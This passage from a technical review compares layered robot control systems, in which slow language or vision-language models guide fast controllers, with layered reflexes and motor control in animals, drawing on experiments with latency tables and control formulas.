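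The language model took 4.13 seconds on average to respond. At the target speed of 4.2 metres a second, the car travels about 17 metres in that time, so the model could never steer around an obstacle by itself. It could still choose a good side to pass on. In the first of three scenarios, the full system finished in 14.9 seconds and deviated sideways by at most 3.7 metres. The predictive controller alone took 17.0 seconds and deviated by up to 6.3 metres.

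Every version used the same predictive controller, settings and rate of ten updates a second, and only the path it followed differed. The result is good evidence that slow advice can improve a fast controller. But Chen and colleagues report only successful runs, which leaves out any crashes that bad advice caused, and they did not test a single network that does all the driving.

### Text above a fast controller

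*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison in seven video-game environments. In its system, Instruct-to-Act, a vision-language model writes occasional instructions and a smaller network of 800 million parameters plays the game. The smaller network is a world-model controller, which learns to predict what will happen next and practises in those predictions.

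To teach the controller language, the team recorded it playing and afterwards had GPT-4o write an instruction that would have led to each short stretch of play. The controller then learned to reproduce each stretch from its instruction. The table compares the combination with each of its parts. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

| Game | GPT-4o with controller | GPT-4o alone | Controller alone |
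|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 891 | 670 | 809 |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | 11.7 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Crafter | 14.1 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepMind Lab maze | 76 | 56 | 67 |
| Overcooked | 193.2 | 180.4 | 170.2 |
| Pico Park | 70.1 | 50.3 | 30.7 |
| MindCraft | 70.2 | 50.2 | 40.0 |

On its own, the controller outscored GPT-4o at Atari, Crafter and the maze, while GPT-4o did better at Minecraft and the three cooperative games. The two combined beat either one alone in all seven games. All versions had the same observations and actions, but the controller was trained for about 23 hours on each game and GPT-4o was not. Qwen-VL-2.5-72B, which the team fine-tuned to play directly, is a fairer comparison. It also scored lower in all seven games than the same model did when it wrote instructions for the controller.

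In Minecraft, a new instruction arrived about 51 game steps, or roughly 1.4 seconds, after the controller had finished the old one. The game ran at 37.5 steps a second when the controller kept playing in the meantime, and at 13.4 when it had to wait. A game character does not fall over after a second of poor control, as a robot might, so these results support separating planning from action more than they support any particular design for motor control.

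The experiment also shows a weakness in checking only the text of instructions. In tests on three of the games, the controller followed between 86 and 97 per cent of new instructions, and most failures came from vague ones such as "explore a bit more". A safety layer could therefore approve a harmless instruction and the controller could still make a different motion, so the last check has to be on the controller's commands. Readable messages helped the team find faults, however. In 96 of 100 failures in Overcooked, the planners had given two cooks nearly the same job, and only three failures came from a controller that did not follow its instruction.

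In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) found that how well the lower layer follows instructions matters for robots too. They placed Gemini models above a VLA on a two-armed robot, mostly in simulation, and changed one component at a time. A VLA with extra training in the test simulator did worst, especially on long tasks, probably because it had become worse at following reworded instructions. The upper model's size mattered little once the model could reason before answering.

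Handing control back to the upper model every four to eight seconds worked nearly as well as doing so more often, so a latency of a second or two is not much of a handicap at that level. Information also gets lost before it reaches the upper model. The model planned better when Hu and colleagues supplemented the camera images with a text description, taken from the simulator, of which objects were touching.

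### Adding a path to the text

A drawn path can supply some of the geometry that text lacks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning*, used a 4-billion-parameter manager model to list the finished and remaining steps of a task and predict the hand's path across the camera image. The software draws this path onto the image, and a version of π0.5 trained to follow such lines moves the arm. If the robot fails to pick up an object, that step stays on the list and the manager predicts a new path.

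The manager runs about twice a second and the VLA about ten times a second on a workstation graphics card, both as layers above the usual joint servo.

On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that require reasoning, the average score rose from 0.24 for π0.5 alone to 0.39. Most of the benefit came from a better understanding of the task. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.42 on indirect instructions, but only from 0.22 to 0.23 on unfamiliar categories of object. A line across an image has no depth and does not show how to turn the hand, which may limit how much it helps with the grasp itself.

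The same manager raised the score of a different VLA, StarVLA, from 0.18 to 0.24. On a real Franka arm, the layered system handled new objects and instructions better than plain π0.5 trained on the same 100 demonstrations. But the layered system also had 4 billion more parameters and a manager trained on other data, so the split may not account for all of the improvement.

### How much work to give each layer

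Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, come closest to testing the split by itself. Their slow layer predicts a rough version of each movement, and their fast layer turns it into an exact one. To make the rough version, they scale each part of an action $a$ to lie between −1 and 1 and divide that range into $N$ equal levels:

$$\text{level}=\left\lfloor \frac{a+1}{2}\,N\right\rfloor$$

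With ten levels, an action of 0.33 falls in level 6, which covers 0.2 to 0.4. With two levels, the slow layer gives only the direction, and with 100 it has to predict the movement almost exactly. The number of levels, $N$, therefore controls how much of the work each layer does.

The undivided version has an action network of 24 layers. The split version uses 12 layers for the rough prediction and 12 for the exact one, so both versions have 2.287 billion trainable parameters. They were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. The last column shows the effect of an extra image encoder, which increases the number of trainable parameters by 20 per cent.

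| Levels in the rough movement | Success at equal size | Success with the extra encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 79.0% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 93.9% |

A good split gained 6.8 points at equal size, but a bad one did worse than no split. When the slow layer has to be precise, it makes more mistakes, and these carry over to the fast layer. Wei and colleagues tested only four values of $N$, so the best value could lie anywhere between 2 and 50. The 79.0 per cent figure is low mainly because success fell to 38.6 per cent in one group of tasks.

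Dividing the problem seems to have made it easier to learn, which would explain the gain at equal size. Speed does not explain it, because both versions ran all their stages in order on every call.

The full model does use its slow layer less often, once for every $M$ calls to the fast one, and this cut the average latency from 220 to 122 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. The averages for $M$ of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 122, 112, 107 and 104 milliseconds, which fit

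$$\text{average latency}\approx\frac{60}{M}+92$$

The "slow" layer takes about 60 milliseconds per call and the "fast" one about 92, presumably because the fast layer refines its output in several passes. A call that uses both takes about 152 milliseconds. Splitting a large model in two does not by itself create a layer fast enough for balance or stiff contact.

The next table shows how evenly each comparison treated the two sides.

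| Comparison | Training data | Model size | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, equal-size version | same | same | same |
| Wei and colleagues, full model | same | larger when split | same graphics card |
| Tang and colleagues, against GPT-4o alone | extra game training when split | larger when split | same observations and actions |
| Chen and colleagues | extra pretrained models when split | larger when split | same predictive controller and simulator |
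| Liu and colleagues, real arm | same demonstrations, extra data for the manager | larger when split | same robot |

### Leaving out the middle layer

If a large model can reason well enough, a robot may not need a learned layer between it and the body controller. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Stanford and Caltech by connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of skills. The model can use these skills to make the robot navigate, pick up and put down objects, open drawers and take objects out of them. Each skill returns its result, so the model can choose another action if one fails.

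The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen and built a 3D model of it. When someone asked for medicine that was out of view, it used stored images to find the right drawer, fetched the medicine and handed it over. In another run it gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. It did all this without a VLA or any training in that kitchen.

The skills still rely on fast body control beneath them, and they contain much of the knowledge that a VLA would otherwise learn. To open a drawer, for example, Astra only has to select the skill and its target, and the skill makes the robot line up with the handle, hook it and walk backwards. Huh and colleagues present demonstrations rather than success rates, and they speed up the video of taking an object from a drawer by as much as 14 times. The demonstrations show that the middle layer can be optional for slow household jobs, but not that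 a robot works better without it.

Other G1 projects divide control similarly. In *ATLAS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 runs on an external computer while a learned body controller runs on the robot. *HITCH* (2026) gives a vision-language model more control over posture. A planner turns the model's output into whole-body targets, and a learned controller tracks them. The robot completed 13 of 20 carrying trials and 6 of 10 navigation trials without real-world training data.

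### When walking and handling affect each other

The main objection to splitting is the interference between arms and legs that led engineers to learned whole-body controllers. Suppose a 61-kilogram robot picks up a 5-kilogram box and holds it half a metre in front of its ankles. Its combined centre of mass moves forward by

$$\frac{5\times0.5}{61+5}\approx0.038\ \text{m}$$

That uses more than a third of the 10 centimetres of foot that the robot in the earlier example has in front of its ankles. A controller that plans the whole movement can lean the body back before the box leaves the table, but a separate balance controller that receives only arm positions cannot allow for the weight until the robot starts to tip.

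Controllers that take turns can fail at the handover, when one leaves the robot in a position the next can't work from. For example, the walking controller may stop the robot slightly too far from a shelf for the arm controller, which can't take a step, to reach the object. If each handover has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, a robot has only a 54 per cent chance of getting through 61 of them, as many as there were actions in Figure's dishwasher run.

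Boston Dynamics gives similar reasons for training one model to coordinate the whole body of its Atlas humanoid. The Toyota Research Institute (2025) reported a joint demonstration in which Atlas, using a Large Behavior Model, walked and handled objects in one long, continuous sequence.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a whole-body system on the AgiBot X2 humanoid succeeded 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for a system built from separate modules. The modular system had no VLA, so the two differed in more than how they divided the body. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs actions directly, succeeded only 56.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that removing the boundaries between modules is not enough on its own.

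This objection applies mainly to splitting control by body part or task stage. Layers that run at different speeds can each control the whole body, as System 0 and SONIC do beneath their larger models.

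## What animal motor control shows about layered loops

Animals had layered control long before engineers did, and Matni and colleagues list human movement as an example of it, alongside power grids and the internet. When something pushes a person's arm, the nervous system responds several times, first quickly and crudely, then more slowly and skillfully. This closely resembles a servo running beneath a planner in how speed differs between layers, but the resemblance is poor in how authority is divided, because the slower parts of the nervous system can retune or outweigh the fast ones.

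### A knock to a person's elbow

Suppose the passer-by in the earlier example knocks the elbow of the person carrying the full cup. The person's muscles resist before any nerve has carried a signal. Zhang and Deng explain that an active muscle pulls harder when stretched, like a spring. Tensing the muscles on both sides of a joint stiffens the joint without moving it, and people can do this when they expect a bump.

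The stretch also excites sensors inside the muscle, called muscle spindles. They signal to the spinal cord, which sends a command straight back to the same muscle. Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, put the start of this short-latency reflex at 20 to 25 milliseconds after the stretch begins. Electrodes pick up activity in the muscle at that point, and the force builds up a little later. The brain cannot have taken part, because a signal needs 20 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the arm to the brain and about 20 more to return, according to *Dynamic Causal Modeling of the Cortical Responses to Wrist Perturbations*.

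A second burst of muscle activity, the long-latency reflex, starts at about 50 milliseconds, which is just enough time for a signal to travel to the brain and back. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* reports that this burst appears only if the stretch lasts longer than about 35 milliseconds, so a brief tap sets off only the spinal reflex. Voluntary corrections in the upper arm begin at about 100 milliseconds.

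The water in the cup reaches its steepest tilt about 75 milliseconds after a sharp knock. Both reflexes start before then, but a deliberate correction starts later. Neither reflex receives information about the water from the knocked muscle, however, so a person who keeps the cup level probably relies a good deal on springy muscles and on having tensed the arm beforehand.

### Grip and sight

If the cup starts to slide between the fingers, sensors in the skin detect the slip and the fingers tighten. The stretch reflex is little help here, because the arm may not have moved. Zhang and Deng cite a delay of 74 ± 9 milliseconds from a tiny slip to the rise in grip force. A deliberate response to touch takes 150 milliseconds or more.

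The often-quoted figure of 74 milliseconds for the human grip reflex describes a favourable case. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, the median reaction took 192 milliseconds when the load on the fingers suddenly rose, and 274 when the surface suddenly became more slippery. According to *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control*, people who have started to respond need another 50 to 100 milliseconds to build up substantial force, which is too late to save a grip once an object is sliding freely. People avoid most such failures by squeezing slightly harder than necessary from the start.

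Visual corrections are slower still. Zhang and Deng put the fastest at roughly 100 milliseconds or more, and *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* gives a delay of about 160 milliseconds from eye to arm. The same paper notes that top table-tennis players complete a forehand topspin stroke in under 200 milliseconds. With a 160-millisecond delay, only what the player sees in the first 40 milliseconds can still change the stroke.

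| Response | Starts after | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle springiness | no delay | the muscle itself |
| Short-latency stretch reflex | 20–25 ms | spinal cord |
| Long-latency stretch reflex | about 50 ms | partly through the brain |
| Grip reflex | about 75 ms at best | above the spinal cord, at least in part |
| Voluntary correction of the upper arm | about 100 ms | brain |
| Visual correction of the arm | 100–160 ms | eyes and brain |

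The fastest set-up of π0.5 described earlier, with a total delay of about 130 milliseconds, would sit near the bottom of this table. A large robot model can now react about as quickly as a person who corrects a movement by eye. But people also have faster loops beneath the visual one, and without those faster loops they would drop and spill far more. Zhang and Deng describe experiments in which people had their fingertips numbed but their hands left in full view. They could still pick up some objects, but they squeezed much too hard and dropped others.

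### Rhythms from the spinal cord and steady eyes

Some lower layers do more than react. Networks of nerve cells called central pattern generators produce the rhythm of walking and running in the spinal cord, and of breathing and chewing in the brainstem. According to Zhang and Deng, these networks generate the rhythm on their own, and the brainstem sends the spinal networks commands to start and to change speed. This resembles a Unitree G1 setup in which a large model sends a walking velocity to a separate controller that moves the legs.

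The eyes have one of the clearest pairs of fast and slow loops. A reader can test this by holding one hand still at arm's length while shaking their head from side to side, then keeping their head still and moving the hand. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* that the moving hand begins to blur at one or two cycles a second, but the still hand stays sharp until the head shakes more than 20 times a second.

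When the head moves, balance organs in the inner ear measure its motion, and a short pathway through the brainstem turns the eyes the opposite way within about 10 milliseconds. This reflex handles very little information, just the speed of the head in three dimensions. When the hand moves instead, the eyes have to follow it by sight, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds. This slower visual loop is precise, and it also corrects whatever drift the reflex leaves.

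### Why one nerve has thick fibres and another has thin ones

The two nerves that feed these loops differ in the number and thickness of their fibres. The vestibular nerve, from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres with an average diameter of 3 micrometres. The optic nerve has about a million, averaging 0.6 micrometres. The optic nerve therefore has fifty times as many fibres, but they fill only about twice as much space (estimated as the number of fibres times the square of their diameter). Thicker fibres conduct faster, but fewer separate channels fit in the same space.

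Nakahira and colleagues built a model to explain when each kind is better. It describes a mountain biker who tries to stay in the middle of a trail:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+w(t)+u(t)$$

Here $x$ is the rider's distance from the middle, $w$ is the disturbance from bumps and bends, and $u$ is the steering correction. If the correction comes $T$ steps late and the nerves can carry only $R$ bits per step, then disturbances of at most one unit per step can produce an error of at least

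$$\max(0,T)+\frac{1}{2^{R}-1}$$

The first term accounts for delay, since an uncorrected disturbance can add as much as one more unit with every step. The second accounts for coarse signals, and it falls from one unit at one bit per step to 0.14 at three bits and almost zero at seven.

The total delay $T$ is the nerve's own signalling delay $T_s$ plus any other delays, minus whatever warning the rider gets. A bend in the trail is visible in advance, but a bump usually isn't. The nerve's thickness then ties speed to detail:

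$$R=\lambda\,T_s$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the space and energy the body spends on the nerve. For a given $\lambda$, halving the delay also halves the amount of information.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, bumps and bends are equally large, there are no other delays, and the rider sees each bend 20 steps ahead. If one kind of nerve serves both the reflex and the planning layer, the best signalling delay is about 5 steps, and the two layers' errors add up to 9.8 units. If each layer can have its own kind, the reflex does best with a delay of about 4 steps. The planning layer can use a slower nerve that carries more detail, with a delay of the full 20 steps, because the advance warning cancels the delay. The total error then falls to 7.5 units.

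The bumps account for 7.1 of those 7.5 units. Better planning could remove at most the last 0.3 or so, because a planner cannot prepare for a disturbance that gives no warning. This is a small example of the rate claim, which holds only for the part of the disturbance that nobody can foresee. The same reasoning explains why large robot models do well with shirts but poorly with cups that get knocked.

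### The steering task

Nakahira and colleagues tested the model on four people, who used a gaming wheel to follow a trail on a screen. In one condition the trail was straight, but a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In another the trail had bends but no bumps, and a third had both. The error in the third condition correlated with the sum of the errors in the other two (coefficient 0.57) and did not differ significantly from that sum in size.

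A second experiment changed the limits of the control loop. In some runs, the software delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or showed the trail up to 0.8 seconds earlier. In others, it limited steering to between one and seven bits. Some runs combined the two, with finer steering always bringing more delay. Once the team allowed for the error people make anyway, the error from both limits together was roughly the sum of their separate effects. This matches the two terms in the formula.

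The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence for layering. In any linear system, the response to two disturbances is the sum of the responses to each, whether one controller handles them or several. A rider with a single control layer could therefore have produced the same additive errors. A correlation of 0.57 also leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and four people is a very small sample. To test layering more directly, an experimenter would have to slow or weaken one loop and leave the other alone.

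Another limit, which Nakahira and colleagues point out, is that their participants sat in a steady chair, so the bumps did not shake their heads. On a real trail, a bump also blurs the view of the next bend, so the errors of the two layers may no longer simply add. Robots have the same problem when a stumble shakes the camera that the large model depends on.

### The cortex inside the reflex

The nervous system's control layers overlap. The long-latency reflex is faster than any voluntary response, yet part of it runs through the primary motor cortex, which also helps produce voluntary movement.

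*Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* (Pruszynski, 2014) reviews evidence that the motor cortex contributes to the reflex response to a push. In monkeys, some cells in the motor cortex connect directly to motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscles. These cortical cells respond to a push early enough to contribute to the reflex, and they affect the muscle more strongly during a push than while the animal holds still.

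The second kind of evidence comes from people with Klippel–Feil syndrome, whose nerve pathways from the motor cortex branch to both sides of the body. When an experimenter stretches a finger muscle on one hand, the short-latency reflex appears only in that hand. The long-latency reflex appears in both, so its signal must have passed through the motor cortex or something above it.

The third piece of evidence comes from *Primary motor cortex underlies multi-joint integration for fast feedback control*, in which Pruszynski, Kurtzer and colleagues combined pushes to the arm with magnetic pulses over the motor cortex, which make muscles twitch. When they timed the twitch for 65 milliseconds after the push, the muscle responded more strongly than the separate twitch and reflex added together. At 25 milliseconds, when only the spinal cord could be involved, there was no extra response.

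The same study shows why the longer pathway through the cortex is useful. Because the upper arm and forearm pull on each other, motion at one joint does not reveal which joint was pushed. The team chose pushes that turned the elbow but did not move the shoulder, so sensors at the shoulder had nothing to detect even though the shoulder muscles had to respond. Cells in the monkeys' motor cortex combined information from both joints and computed the right shoulder response within about 50 milliseconds. A robot's joint servo that measures only its own angle could not do this.

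The reflex also depends on what the animal is trying to do. In *Distributed task-specific processing of somatosensory feedback for voluntary motor control*, Omrani, Murnaghan and colleagues pushed monkeys' arms in the same way while the monkeys either had to hold a hand on a target or watched a film. The muscles began to respond 34 milliseconds after the push in both cases, but from 45 milliseconds on, the response was much smaller during the film. Activity in the motor cortex had already begun to differ at 38 milliseconds. When the push was instead a signal to move to a new target, the target's position affected activity in the motor cortex at about 65 milliseconds and in the muscles at about 85.

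Torell and colleagues found a similar progression in recordings from two groups of 16 people. The spinal reflex depended mainly on the load on the arm and the direction of the push, whereas the last part of the long-latency reflex, from 75 to 99 milliseconds, depended heavily on where the person was about to reach. Responses therefore become more skilled gradually as the delay increases, with no clear line between a rigid reflex and a flexible plan.

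Researchers have not settled how much of this the motor cortex does by itself. Pruszynski notes that muscles can be active in the long-latency period without the motor cortex. In *The ipsilateral motor cortex does not contribute to long-latency stretch reflex amplitude*, Fox and Shemmell (2013) temporarily suppressed the motor cortex that controls the arm. The reflex became weaker, but people could still adjust its strength, so other parts of the nervous system must help set it.

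### Slow layers that retune fast ones

Even the spinal reflex depends partly on the plan. Papaioannou and Dimitriou (2021), in *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, recorded from single nerve fibres in people who had seen a target but had not yet received the signal to reach for it. If the planned movement would stretch a muscle, the spindles in that muscle began to fire less about 80 milliseconds after the target appeared, while the muscle itself showed no change.

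Weakening the stretch reflex before a movement makes sense because the reflex would otherwise resist that movement. When a robot arm pushed a person's hand during a long enough pause before a planned movement, the short-latency reflex was weaker in muscles that the movement would stretch. The effect disappeared when the muscle was already working against a load. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, cite evidence that such tuning takes more than 250 milliseconds of preparation.

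The slow layer is far too slow to react to the push, but it can set in advance how strongly the fast layer responds. A large model that sets an arm's stiffness, as suggested earlier, would do much the same. But if the large model can turn down a verified safety layer meant to restrain it, any guarantee has to cover every setting the model might output.

### A sum without a veto

The commands from all these layers meet at the motor neurons in the spinal cord. About a million fibres descend from the cortex, mostly to intermediate cells that in turn drive some hundred thousand motor neurons. According to Zhang and Deng, what a motor neuron sends to its muscle depends largely on a sum:

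$$\text{drive}=\text{cortex}+\text{brainstem}+\text{reflex}$$

When commands add together, a strong enough one can outweigh the others. For example, someone carrying a hot dish can hold on to it until there is somewhere to put it down, even though a reflex is pulling the hand away. A safety filter works differently, because its limit holds however large a command the model sends.

*Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* argues that the brain is therefore a poor example of a strict hierarchy, in which each level commands the one below. Its parts limit one another in both directions and at several speeds. The drive to breathe may come closest to final authority, since people can hold their breath only for a while before it overrides them. But that override takes many seconds and belongs to a slow process that keeps the body alive, whereas the authority claim assigns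 final authority to a fast controller.

### Delays that chips do not share

Much of the nervous system's layering compensates for slow nerve signals. A signal that travels roughly a metre from hand to brain in 25 milliseconds moves at about 40 metres a second. At that speed, a signal in an animal with nerves three times as long would take 75 milliseconds each way. To keep the delay at 25 milliseconds, the nerves would have to conduct three times as fast. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so each fibre would need nine times the cross-sectional area. A larger body falls more slowly, which gives it more time to react, but by the pendulum formula a body three times as tall has only about 1.7 times as long.

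An electrical signal crosses a metre of cable in about 5 nanoseconds, so a robot, unlike an animal, doesn't need to put its fast loops near its joints. One computer in the torso could run them all. A robot's delays come from its cameras, motors and computation. In people, computation seems to account for little of the total delay. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* attributes only about 15 of the 100 to 150 milliseconds in a grip response to central processing. Even the fastest version of π0.5 takes 44 milliseconds for computation, which a better chip could shorten.

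The trade-off between size and speed in Figure's three networks looks like the one in nerves. But hardware, unlike a person's nerves, gains memory bandwidth with each generation. Biology is good evidence that dividing work by speed helps when the parts are slow, but an engineer can't use it to predict how slow a chip will be in five years or to decide where the boundary between layers should lie.

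A robot's lowest loop has to be faster than the comparison with animals suggests. A person's fastest arm reflex takes 20 milliseconds, which is enough because the muscles act like springs and push back immediately when the arm is disturbed. A stiff industrial arm has no such springs, so its controller has to produce that push in software within about a millisecond.

Animals also make up for slow nerves by predicting. The brain uses a copy of each command to forecast what the movement should feel like, then corrects the difference between the forecast and the actual sensation. VLASH uses a simple version of the same idea when it estimates where a robot's arm will be at the start of the next chunk, though neither VLASH nor the brain can forecast a knock.

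### Learned reflexes and proofs

If animal motor control supports any of the three camps of robot builders, it supports the one that would train every layer. Pruszynski describes experiments in which people moved a handle while a machine pushed on it in an unfamiliar way. Their long-latency reflexes changed as they learned, most of all in those who learned best. Nakahira and colleagues suggest that practice moves parts of a skill from slow, flexible layers to faster, more rigid ones. For example, a beginner must think about when to release a ball, whereas a skilled thrower relies on the force and stiffness of the fingers. This resembles training a small network to take over work from a large one, though the account of throwing is an interpretation, not a test of the theory.

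Animals have no equivalent of a verified controller. Evolution and practice have tested their reflexes on an enormous scale, but engineers fall back on testing when they have no proof, and animals still trip, collide and drop things. Reflexes that allow an occasional fall can persist under natural selection if the animal usually survives. A company whose 61-kilogram robot works beside a child needs a much lower failure rate, and it may want a fixed limit on speed or force that no command can override. Animals may need to exceed a safe force to escape a predator, but robots don't, so the lack of such a limit in animals is no argument against building one.

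Most of this evidence also comes from experiments that apply a single push to the arm of someone sitting still. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, a review of both fields, warns that too much emphasis on isolated, simple tasks hides the harder problems of movement. It is much less clear how the layers share control when a person catches a falling cup while stepping over a toy, and a household robot will also have to combine movements like these.
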